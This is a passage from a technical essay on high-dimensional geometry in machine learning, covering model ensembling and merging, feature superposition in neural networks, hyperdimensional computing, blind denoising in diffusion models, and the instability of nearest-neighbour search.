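Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. If the third is wrong only when exactly one of the first two is wrong, and always wrong then, all three are never wrong together. If it is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. This matters because a method that picks one of the models' answers can't succeed on a question that all of them get wrong.

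Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a Gaussian model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, on a harder mix of questions, the best model scored 85% and at least one model was right 97% of the time. Closing that gap requires knowing which model to trust on each question. On an easier mix, the best model scored 92% and at least one was right 97% of the time, but four programs for choosing a model captured almost none of the possible gain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority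 vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to run as one. Merging avoids this by combining the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single network. If a network's output changed linearly with its weights, averaging the weights would give exactly the average of the predictions. The output is roughly linear for small changes in the weights, so people usually merge models that started from the same pre-trained network. Networks trained from different random starts may order their units differently, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated units.

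Merging can also combine different skills. In task arithmetic, which *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes as a simple baseline, a task vector is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model. Adding several task vectors to the base model's weights is meant to produce one model that can do all the tasks.

*No Task Left Behind* (2025) reports that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to orthogonal. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions should be, since two random directions among a billion weights have a cosine of about 0.00003. Adding an orthogonal vector leaves the component along the first task vector unchanged. Averaging M orthogonal vectors of equal length keeps only 1/M of each, or a tenth with ten tasks. Adding all ten in full keeps every change but moves the model √10 times as far from the base as a single task does.

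The best evidence that orthogonality matters is a 2024 experiment by Xiong and colleagues, who increased the cosine between task vectors while keeping each model's performance on its own task fixed. The merged model's performance collapsed. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this result to support its claim that the near-zero cosines it measured are harmless.

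Models can merge badly even when their task vectors are nearly orthogonal. *DisTaC* (2025) found that task vectors could differ in length by a factor of five to seven between two settings, and that including a single long vector made every merging method worse, with losses of up to 14%. If two orthogonal vectors have lengths 1 and 6, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the long one and 0.16 with the short one, so the merged model behaves mostly like the model with the long vector. Tasks can also interfere when the cosine between their vectors is zero. For small changes, the effect of one task's vector on another task's inputs depends on its dot product with the gradient of the output on those inputs with respect to the weights, and that gradient may not point along the other task's vector.

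*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proposes a different explanation. After one pass through the training data, a task vector is proportional to the negative gradient of that task's loss at the base model, so adding task vectors resembles one step of training on all the tasks together. Further training makes this approximation worse. Consistent with this, models trained until they stopped improving often merged no better than models trained for a single pass. *Model Merging* (2026) also concludes that models closer to the base are easier to merge.

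This explanation accounts for the effect of training length, which a cosine near zero does not, and it doesn't require the task vectors to be orthogonal. Both explanations can hold, since a short step can also be nearly perpendicular to the others. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) found that the properties that predict a successful merge depend on the merging method and the partner model, so a single measure such as the cosine is unlikely to predict the result in general.

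## Storing many features in one neural representation

Near-orthogonality may also explain how one network can represent so many things at once. A layer of a language model might have 4,096 activations, but the model has to track far more properties of a text, such as its language, its topic and the people it mentions. A feature is a property that the network represents, here as a direction in activation space. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not exactly orthogonal.

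### Writing and reading features

Give each of n features a random direction w_i of length 1, and let x_i be the strength of feature i in the current input, which is 0 if the feature is inactive. The activation vector is the sum

a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_n w_n

To read feature i, take the dot product of a with w_i. Since w_i·w_i = 1, this gives

w_i·a = x_i + Σ x_j (w_i·w_j), summing over all the other features j

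Interference is the total error that the other active features add when one feature is read out with a dot product. Dot products between random directions in d dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1/d, so if s other features are active with strength 1, the interference has variance s/d and standard deviation √(s/d).

With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.11. Suppose the network stores a million features and counts a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5. An inactive feature crosses this threshold only if the interference exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. So about 3 inactive features will look active, and the chance of missing any of the 50 active ones is about 1 in 8,000.

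| Active features s | Standard deviation of the interference | Inactive features that look active | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.00008 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 76,000 | 38 |

This works because the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 raises false readings from 3 to 690, while doubling the number of stored features raises them from 3 to 6. If we allow one false reading on average, about 45 features can be active when the network stores a million, and about 28 when it stores a billion.

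The scheme works only if the features are sparse, because at most d of the readings are independent. An arbitrary on-off pattern over a million features takes a million bits to specify, but a pattern with exactly 50 active features takes only about 780, or 0.19 bits for each of the 4,096 coordinates.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active, each has a reading of 1.31 instead of 1, and a threshold of 0.5 still identifies the active features correctly. If the two active features are not neighbours, each has a reading of 0.19 and the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62, so the threshold selects only that inactive feature. If all five are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

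The variance of the interference is the sum of the features' squared strengths divided by d, so one feature with strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features with strength 1. A few dominant directions in the activations can therefore make many weaker features hard to detect.

### Random indexing and hyperdimensional computing

People summed random vectors in this way long before anyone studied superposition in trained networks. In *Random Indexing of Text Samples for Latent Semantic Analysis*, Kanerva, Kristoferson and Holst (2000) represented words by the texts in which they occur. The usual method built a table with one row per word and one column per text sample, which measured 60,000 by 30,000 in a well-known 1997 experiment. This gave every sample its own axis, exactly perpendicular to the others.

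Kanerva and colleagues instead gave each sample a random vector of 1,800 coordinates, with a few set to 1 or −1 (four of each, for example) and the rest to 0. Each time a word occurred in a sample, they added the sample's vector to the word's row. With eight non-zero coordinates, about 96% of pairs of these vectors share no non-zero position, so they are exactly orthogonal.

On a synonym test with four choices per question, the normalised rows scored 48–51%. The 1997 experiment scored 36% with its 30,000 columns and 64% after compressing them to 300 by a method similar to principal component analysis. The two experiments used different texts, so the comparison is rough.

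Single samples can't be recovered from the rows for common words. For a word that occurs in 10,000 samples, the interference has a standard deviation of √(10,000/1,800), or about 2.4, which hides the signal of 1 from any one sample. The synonym test doesn't need to recover samples because it only compares rows with one another, and random vectors approximately preserve lengths and angles, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Sahlgren's *An Introduction to Random Indexing* points out another advantage, that new texts change the numbers in the table but never add columns. Later versions, which used neighbouring words as the context and reduced words to their base forms, scored up to 72% on the synonym test.

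Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, turned the idea into a general way of computing. Each item gets a random string of 10,000 bits. As in Koski's example, any two strings differ in about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Two operations combine strings. Adding strings takes a majority vote in each position, so the result resembles each of them. Multiplying two strings writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, and the result resembles neither. Multiplying by the same string again undoes the operation.

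One of Kanerva's examples is the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" He describes the United States by multiplying the string for "currency" by the string for "dollar", "capital" by "Washington", and "name" by "USA", then adding the three products. The sum agrees with each product in about 75% of positions, so multiplying it by "dollar" gives a string that differs from "currency" in about 2,500 of 10,000 positions. Multiplying that by a similar description of Mexico gives a string that differs from "peso" in about 3,750 positions. An unrelated string would differ in about 5,000, which is 25 standard deviations more, so a search for the closest stored string will find "peso".

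Kanerva wrote that high dimensionality "can be a blessing" because random strings are easy to tell apart. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2021) credits him with the name "hyperdimensional computing" and Gayler (2003) with the field's other common name, "vector symbolic architectures". In *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, Kanerva (2025) still uses vectors of around 10,000 dimensions, now to model how people and animals learn.

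### What small networks learn

A neural network learns its feature directions in training, whereas the designer of a hyperdimensional computing system picks them at random. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training produces superposition by training small networks to compress n features into d activations, with d smaller than n, and then recover them. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. To recover a feature, the network took the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, added an adjustable constant (the bias) and replaced negative results with 0 (an operation called ReLU). Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

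With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero:

| Chance that a feature is zero | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features in perpendicular directions, the others not stored |
| 80% | The four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions, the fifth not stored |
| 90% | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

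Rare features can share a dimension because they are seldom active at the same time. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. If it stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the average squared error is p/3. If it stores them in opposite directions, a single active feature causes no error, because ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to 0. Errors occur only when both are active, and the average squared error is p²/3. For features that are active 5% of the time, sharing the dimension causes one twentieth of the error of dropping a feature.

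Without ReLU, each active feature would produce a negative reading for its partner. Elhage and colleagues found that networks without ReLU stored only the d most important features, however sparse the data were.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Depending on how sparse the features were, they formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, and the groups were perpendicular to one another. Each feature therefore interfered strongly with a few others and not at all with the rest, whereas random directions all overlap slightly. The researchers thought there was a good chance that these shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model.

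According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are common or important, or that must be represented accurately, tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare or unimportant features can be packed together with less harm to performance.

### Overlaps and the scaling of language models

The error of language models falls as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important cause. They used a version of the toy model with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and varied how quickly feature frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest.

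Weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero, controlled the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss (the squared error) came from the features it left out. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.2), the loss should in theory fall only as d^(−0.2), where d is the dimension, so doubling the dimension reduces the loss by about 13%.

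A reversed rule that pulled each feature's direction towards length 1 made the network store all the features, so the loss came from overlaps between their directions. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap is at least about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A negative bias of about the same size can suppress this interference, but it also lowers the readings of active features by about 1/√d. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/d, so doubling the dimension halves it.

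The trained networks matched this prediction. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as 1/d^α and got α = 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. When the power law was steeper than about i^(−1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/d.

A study of four language model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and the token's vector in the output layer as its direction. The mean squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is little evidence of how well training arranges the vectors, since random directions have a mean squared cosine of exactly 1/d. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible mean is only 8% below that.

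The loss of the language models is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues fitted it as a constant, for the part of language that no model can predict, plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, where d is the dimension. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, and inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results. With α = 0.91, doubling the dimension removes 47% of the second term. In the Chinchilla models, doubling the dimension also requires about 5.7 times as many parameters.

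An exponent near 1 does not prove that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts 1/d, in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise, though they think it applies mainly to models large relative to their task. Larger models are deeper as well as wider, so the fit mixes the effects of depth and width. Real language models also show strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that the toy model needed, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

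### Why the learned directions are not random

The calculation with random directions assumes that the overlaps have random signs, so they mostly cancel. In real networks, related features often have similar directions and are often active together. If 50 active features each have a cosine of 0.05 with feature i, their contributions add up to 2.5, well above the threshold of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.05 is only about three standard deviations from zero, so even weak clustering could make a feature unreadable.

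One reply is that a feature needs small overlaps only with features that are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks on features that always occurred together. When there was enough room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. For example, with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the interference was between the sets. When there was too little room, the networks placed the co-occurring features side by side, and in the tightest cases merged them. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

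Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlaps between related features can also be useful. They trained a network on Wikipedia passages, treating the presence or absence of each of the 10,000 most frequent words (excluding words such as "the") as a feature. When the network compressed these features strongly, to 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

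The reason is that one word can be evidence for another. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive overlap between their directions usefully raises the reading of "Christmas". A passage that names all twelve months adds little to that reading, because the months' contributions nearly cancel. Words connected with the Beatles were too rare to get nearly independent directions, and the network could hardly recover any of them when it appeared alone. The surrounding words improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. In similar passages without the word, the bias and ReLU suppressed false readings.

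Projecting the data onto the d directions in which words vary together most also needs smaller weights, so weight decay encourages it. The total squared weight is only d, compared with n for giving n features separate directions of length 1.

The twelve months formed a circle, as earlier researchers had found in language models. The same circle appears in a principal component analysis of how often the months occur together in the text. But not every such shape comes from superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network represented each city's coordinates, so plotting the cities along the two directions in its representation that encode them gave a map of the country. The network was 93% accurate with only those two directions and 22% accurate without them, compared with 98% for the full network.

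Listing a network's features one by one can miss these shapes. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a model that stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. A natural arrangement puts the first three at the corners of a triangle and the other two at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to the triangle. Current methods for finding features return five separate vectors, without showing which ones belong to the same game.

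Random directions are therefore a poor description of what networks learn. They do prove that there is enough room for many features, because even a network that placed its features at random could store a million of them. It is less certain whether the results on overlap apply to the internal layers of large models, since Prieto and colleagues studied a much simpler network.

### Computing with superposed features

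Stored features are useful only if the network can compute with them, which takes far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that take a set of input features and compute, for each pair on a given list, whether both features are active. The answers are the output features, and they are in superposition, as are the inputs.

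A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of neurons needed. With m input features there are about m²/2 pairs, and so about (m²/2)^F different lists of F pairs. If one architecture can handle any list just by changing its weights, the weights must contain at least F log₂(m²/2) bits. A layer with d neurons has about d² weights, so if each holds a constant number of bits, F can be at most proportional to d²/log d. The limit holds for any activation function, even when only two input features are active and the network may make some mistakes.

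The number of features that a layer of d neurons can store grows exponentially with d, but the number it can compute grows more slowly than d². For 4,096 neurons, the limit on computed features, d²/log₂ d, is about 1.4 million, leaving out constants. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for more than 10¹⁷ random directions with pairwise cosines between −0.2 and 0.2.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. These networks compute F pairs without errors, using a number of neurons proportional to √F log F, and their outputs can serve as inputs to the next layer. The construction is practical only for very sparse inputs, because with s active features the neuron count includes a factor of s × 2^s, which is more than 10¹⁶ for s = 50. Other constructions may need fewer neurons.

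*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if small errors are allowed, about m^(2/3) neurons can check all pairs of m features, ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the lower limit, because the list of pairs is always the same and the weights don't need to specify it. For general circuits with sparse activity, the paper adds layers to correct errors and shows that a network of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5, which is about 260,000 for 4,096 neurons. Adler and Shavit report that randomly initialised networks are likely to behave like this construction, so training may not have to find it from scratch.

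The limit still leaves room for many more features than neurons. Adler and Shavit cite 2024 work in which Anthropic researchers identified about 12 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably much larger. Again leaving out constants, about 13,000 neurons would be enough to compute 12 million features. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can pass stored features on without computing them again, so the limit then applies to the new features that each layer computes.

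### Single neurons and concepts in the brain

Superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, but some neurons in the brain seem to respond to a single concept. Gorban and colleagues describe a neuron that fired when a patient saw any of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, or read or heard her name, but not when the patient saw 80 pictures of other people. Researchers recorded such neurons with electrodes implanted in patients' medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus.

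Gorban and colleagues explain this selectivity by the high dimension of each neuron's inputs. In rats, a cell in the CA1 area of the hippocampus can receive about 30,000 excitatory connections. A neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold separates those inputs by a hyperplane, like the single-neuron correctors described earlier. If its inputs behave like random points in many dimensions, it can respond to one pattern and ignore almost all others. Even if only a small fraction of the connections are effective, a few dozen would be enough. For random points on a sphere in 50 dimensions, a hyperplane 0.8 of the radius from the center separates one point from 10 billion others with 99% probability.

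In their model, a neuron becomes selective in this way if its connections strengthen when input and output are active together. It can also learn to respond to a new item by associating it with a familiar one. The explanation could therefore work, but the recordings do not test it directly. They also do not establish how selective the neuron was, since a cell that responded to 3% of all people would still have about a 9% chance of responding to none of 80 people. High dimension explains why a cell does not respond to other people, but not why it responds to both a photograph and a spoken name, which affect the senses very differently. That requires either learned associations or earlier processing that makes the two inputs similar.

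Gorban and colleagues cite a dissenting view from Cees van Leeuwen, who argued that neither simple linear models in many dimensions nor non-linear models in few dimensions have much to do with the brain.

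## Estimating the noise in an image from the image alone

Interference between features is noise that a network has to tolerate. Other networks have to find and remove the noise in their input, and the predictable length of a random vector is very useful for this.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to real images, and the network learns to recover the clean images. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. Most diffusion models also receive the noise strength σ at each step, measured as the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. This input is called noise conditioning. A denoiser that receives only the noisy image is called blind.

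### Measuring noise by its length

Let x be a clean image and y = x + σz the noisy one, where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The noise y − x has a length of almost exactly σ√d, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d). A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 12,288 and the spread is 0.6%. Nobody has the clean image x when generating a new picture, but the denoiser's output f(y) can stand in for it:

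estimate of σ = |y − f(y)| / √d

The denoiser's errors affect this estimate. Suppose the clean images lie in a k-dimensional subspace and vary much more within it than the noise does. The denoiser can remove the noise in the other d − k directions, but it can't tell noise inside the subspace from a different image, so y − f(y) has a length of about σ√(d − k). With k = 100 and d = 12,288, the estimate is 0.4% too low. With k = d, the denoiser removes almost nothing and the estimate is close to zero.

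This seems circular, because the denoiser has to know roughly how much noise to remove before anyone can use its output to measure the noise. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, describe what the best possible blind denoiser does. Let f_σ(y) be the best guess at the clean image for someone who knows σ. The blind denoiser with the smallest average squared error is

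f(y) = ∫ f_σ(y) p(σ | y) dσ

The blind denoiser's answer is an average of the guesses for all possible noise levels, weighted by how probable each level is given y. If one level has nearly all the weight, this answer is almost the same as that of a denoiser that receives σ.

The weights are easiest to calculate when there is only one possible clean image x. If all noise levels are equally likely beforehand, the weight of σ is proportional to σ^(−d) e^(−|y−x|²/(2σ²)). It peaks at σ = |y − x|/√d, and the peak has a relative width of about 1/√(2d). In two dimensions, a noise level 10% above the peak is only 2% less likely than the peak. In 12,288 dimensions, a noise level 10% above the peak is about 10⁴⁵ times less likely.

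Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, derived the same width for a single image. They then computed the weights for 15,000 real 64-by-64-pixel images and found that the weights were also well concentrated, most of all when the noise was weak.

### When the data can pass for noise

When many images are possible, a large d is not enough to determine the noise level. In the earlier set of standard Gaussian vectors, a coin toss decides whether to double each one, so its coordinates have variance 1 or 4. A noisy vector whose coordinates have variance 5 could be a doubled vector with noise of variance 1 or an undoubled one with noise of variance 4. The two cases have the same distribution, so increasing d does not help distinguish them.

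Kadkhodaie and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the intrinsic dimension k of the data is small compared with d. They define k as 1 plus the logarithm of the number of tiny balls needed to cover the data. For data in a flat subspace, k is roughly the subspace's dimension multiplied by a logarithm. They prove that the squared relative error in 1/σ² is then at most about 1/d + k²/d², ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/d term comes from the randomness of the noise, and the k²/d² term from variation in the data that resembles noise. The second term is larger when k exceeds √d, which is about 111 for the 64 by 64 colour image.

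An error in the noise level matters only as far as it changes the denoiser's output. The squared size of this change, relative to σ², is at most about k³ times the squared error in the noise level. Multiplying the two gives the error term

k³/d + k⁵/d²

It is one part of a bound on how much the distribution of generated images differs from that of real images with a little noise left in, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other parts come from imperfect training, starting at a finite noise level and taking steps of finite size. The number of steps required in theory grows with k and depends on d only through logarithms.

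The table gives both quantities for d = 12,288, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Intrinsic dimension k | Relative error in 1/σ² | k³/d + k⁵/d² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 148 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 6.7 million |

The noise estimate is still good at k = 100, but the bound on the generated images is useless once k is above about 20. The bound is probably very pessimistic, as one experiment suggests.

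Kadkhodaie and colleagues first tested a mixture of two Gaussian groups with k = 2. They could calculate the best denoiser for this mixture exactly, so only the estimate of the noise level could go wrong. With d = 2, the estimates varied widely and the generated points did not match the two groups. With d = 500, the estimates clustered tightly around the true value and the sampling worked.

They also trained networks on points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian. One network received the two coordinates, and another received the same points with 98 zeros added. The two-input network generated points that were too close together, and its noise level fell too fast at the start and too slowly at the end. The 100-input network generated good samples, and its noise level followed the predicted curve. By the definition above, k is roughly 30 for these data, because the balls must have a radius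 of only about a millionth of a unit. The error term k³/d is then more than 200, so the method worked even though the theorem guarantees nothing here.

Once the program adds noise, the 98 coordinates that were zero contain only noise, so averaging their squares and taking the square root gives σ to within about 7%. The extra dimensions help in this problem only when the noise fills them and the data do not.

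*A statistical theory for blind denoising* (Shen, 2026) shows that this rule is sufficient but not necessary. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on the rate 1/d + k²/d² for all data of intrinsic dimension k. But it also shows that accurate estimates are possible for some data that fill all d dimensions, namely data from strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. Samples from these distributions have predictable lengths, so one can subtract the expected contribution of the data from the squared length of y.

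If the data are Gaussian with a known variance s² in each of d = 12,288 coordinates, subtracting s² from the average squared coordinate of the noisy image y gives an estimate of the noise variance σ² with a standard deviation of (s² + σ²)√(2/d). When the noise is as strong as the data, this standard deviation is about 2.6% of σ². When σ is a tenth of s, it is about 129% of σ², and the estimate is useless. Low-dimensional data don't have this problem, because most directions contain only noise, even when the noise is weak.

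*On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models* (Chávez, 2026) estimates the noise level from the image's squared length, |y|², alone. Chávez warns that this may fail for photographs, whose lengths may be hard to predict because brightness and contrast vary across the whole picture. The paper's comparison of trained models was inconclusive because even its standard models scored far worse than published ones.

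### Faces and bedrooms

In a test on real images, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on about 200,000 photographs of faces (CelebA) and about 300,000 of bedrooms (LSUN), all reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The two networks in each pair differed only in whether they received the noise level. Their denoising errors, averaged over the test images, were almost identical.

Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) report numerical results for one test image in *Blind denoising diffusion models and adaptive sampling algorithms*, a workshop version of the same work. They measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A rise of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in the average squared error.

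| Noise σ, for pixel values from 0 to 1 | Noisy image | Cleaned, σ given | Cleaned, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| 0.02 | 32.6 | 39.7 | 39.5 |
| 0.09 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| 0.33 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| 1.2 | −1.9 | 22.7 | 22.9 |

The largest gap was 0.3 decibels, or about 7% in squared error. The blind network did slightly better at the three highest noise levels.

To generate images, they used the blind network in a loop:

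1. Run the denoiser on the current image y and compute the estimate |y − f(y)|/√d.
2. Stop if the estimate has fallen to 0.05. The loop starts from noise with σ = 4.
3. Otherwise, move y a fixed fraction of the way towards f(y), add a little fresh noise whose strength depends on the estimate, and repeat.

A standard diffusion model instead follows a fixed schedule that sets the noise level σ for each step. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a small separate network to measure the actual noise in the images during generation. The noise fell faster than scheduled, so the standard model received values of σ that were too high, which makes a denoiser blur the image. With the blind method, the estimated and actual noise levels agreed closely.

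They report that the blind method's images looked better than the standard model's at about 100 steps and at about 17,000. This is weaker evidence than the denoising results because they judged the images only by eye and used networks with only 13 million parameters, while common models have hundreds of millions.

### Where removing the noise level hurt

Sun and colleagues retrained several well-known models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images, without noise conditioning, and measured the quality of the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them, and lower is better. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the difference between the noise and the image.

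| Model | Way of generating | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDDPM | Fresh noise at each step | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| ADM | Fresh noise at each step | 2.70 | 5.27 |
| EDM | Deterministic | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| uEDM, a version of EDM designed for blind use | Deterministic | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| Flow matching | Deterministic | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| DDIM | Fresh noise, 1,000 steps | 3.18 | 5.41 |
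| DDIM | Deterministic, 100 steps | 3.99 | 40.90 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that noise conditioning often helps but is not essential. Without it, the FID (lower is better) of the established diffusion models rose by about 70% to 95% even when they didn't fail. Flow matching improved with this sampler, including on 32 by 32 ImageNet images, but got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 with a more accurate sampler (2.53 to 2.63).

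Sun and colleagues removed the noise level from the network's input but kept the fixed step schedule, so any mismatch between the schedule and the actual noise remained. Kadkhodaie and colleagues replaced the schedule as well, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Sun and colleagues also tried giving the networks a noise level that a second network had estimated from the image. The scores were about the same as with no noise level. This suggests that the loss in performance comes from the small remaining uncertainty about σ, not from a blind network's inability to estimate σ.

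Only deterministic DDIM failed completely. In *The Geometry of Noise*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) attribute this to the quantity the network predicts. In DDIM, the network predicts the noise scaled to variance 1, and each correction to the image involves dividing by the noise level, which magnifies even a small error as that level approaches zero. In flow matching, the multiplier on errors stays at 1. Their conclusion that blind models must not predict noise is too strong, since blind iDDPM also predicts noise and reached an FID of 5.51. Sun and colleagues suggest that fresh noise at each step makes the errors more independent, so that they partly cancel, whereas in a deterministic sampler they add up.

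Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues also tested how much dimension helps by embedding points from concentric rings in a plane into spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. In two dimensions, neither blind flow matching nor a blind noise-predicting model could reproduce the rings. Flow matching produced clean rings from 8 dimensions up, while the noise-predicting model scattered points at 8 and 32 and succeeded only at 128. Although CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, deterministic DDIM still failed on them, probably because photographs vary in many more ways than points on a few rings.

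## Where equal distances do harm: nearest neighbours and adversarial examples

When all the stored items are about equally far from a query, it can be hard for a search program to identify the one most like it. A blind denoiser doesn't have this problem, because it only has to estimate how much noise an image contains. Many recommendation systems, search engines and simple classifiers look for nearest neighbours, so the problem matters in practice.

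### The case against nearest neighbours

Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traveller at the centre of a ring of cities. One city is the nearest, but only by a small margin, so knowing which one it is hardly shortens the trip. They call a query unstable, for a chosen ε, if most of the data lie within 1 + ε times the distance to the nearest point. Their argument has four steps:

1. The data points are independent draws from one distribution, and the query is independent of them.
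2. The relative spread of the distances from the query to the data shrinks towards zero as the dimension d grows.
3. For a fixed number of points, the farthest point is then hardly farther away than the nearest.
4. A point that is hardly closer than the rest is not meaningfully more similar to the query.

They proved that the first two steps imply the third. To see how fast this happens, they generated a million points with coordinates uniform between 0 and 1 and averaged the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest over 1,000 queries. The ratio was about 10 million in one dimension, about 10 in ten dimensions and 4 in twenty. It fell in almost the same way for data with correlations between every pair of coordinates. They concluded that nearest-neighbour search can become unstable in as few as 10 to 20 dimensions.

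Collecting more data hardly helps in high dimensions, because halving the distance to the nearest point in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many points. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about a million times in twenty.

The effect was weaker in real data. Beyer and colleagues used colour measurements of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. Only 15% of the queries had at least half the images within three times the distance to the nearest one.

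Nearly equal distances can also slow down search. Database researchers had designed tree-shaped indexes that group nearby points, so that a search can skip most of the data. If all points are almost equally far from the query, the search can skip very little. From published measurements, Beyer and colleagues estimated that reading through the whole data set was faster than using either of two such indexes, the SS-tree and the R*-tree, in every case at ten dimensions.

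### Queries that belong with some of the data

The first step is the weakest, because people rarely search with a vector unrelated to the data. Suppose a database holds a million standard Gaussian vectors, and the query is a copy of one of them with added noise of the same variance as the data. The squared distance from the query to its original is about d, and to every other vector about 3d. The table shows how many of the other vectors are closer to the query than its original is.

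| Dimension d | Expected number of other vectors closer than the original |
|---|---|
| 3 | 154,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.0001 |

As d grows, the distances among the stored vectors become nearly equal, but the search gets more reliable because the random variation that could hide the original also shrinks. Beyer and colleagues accepted that search works for a query close to a stored point or inside a cluster. They added that if the query lies outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster becomes as arbitrary as choosing the nearest point.

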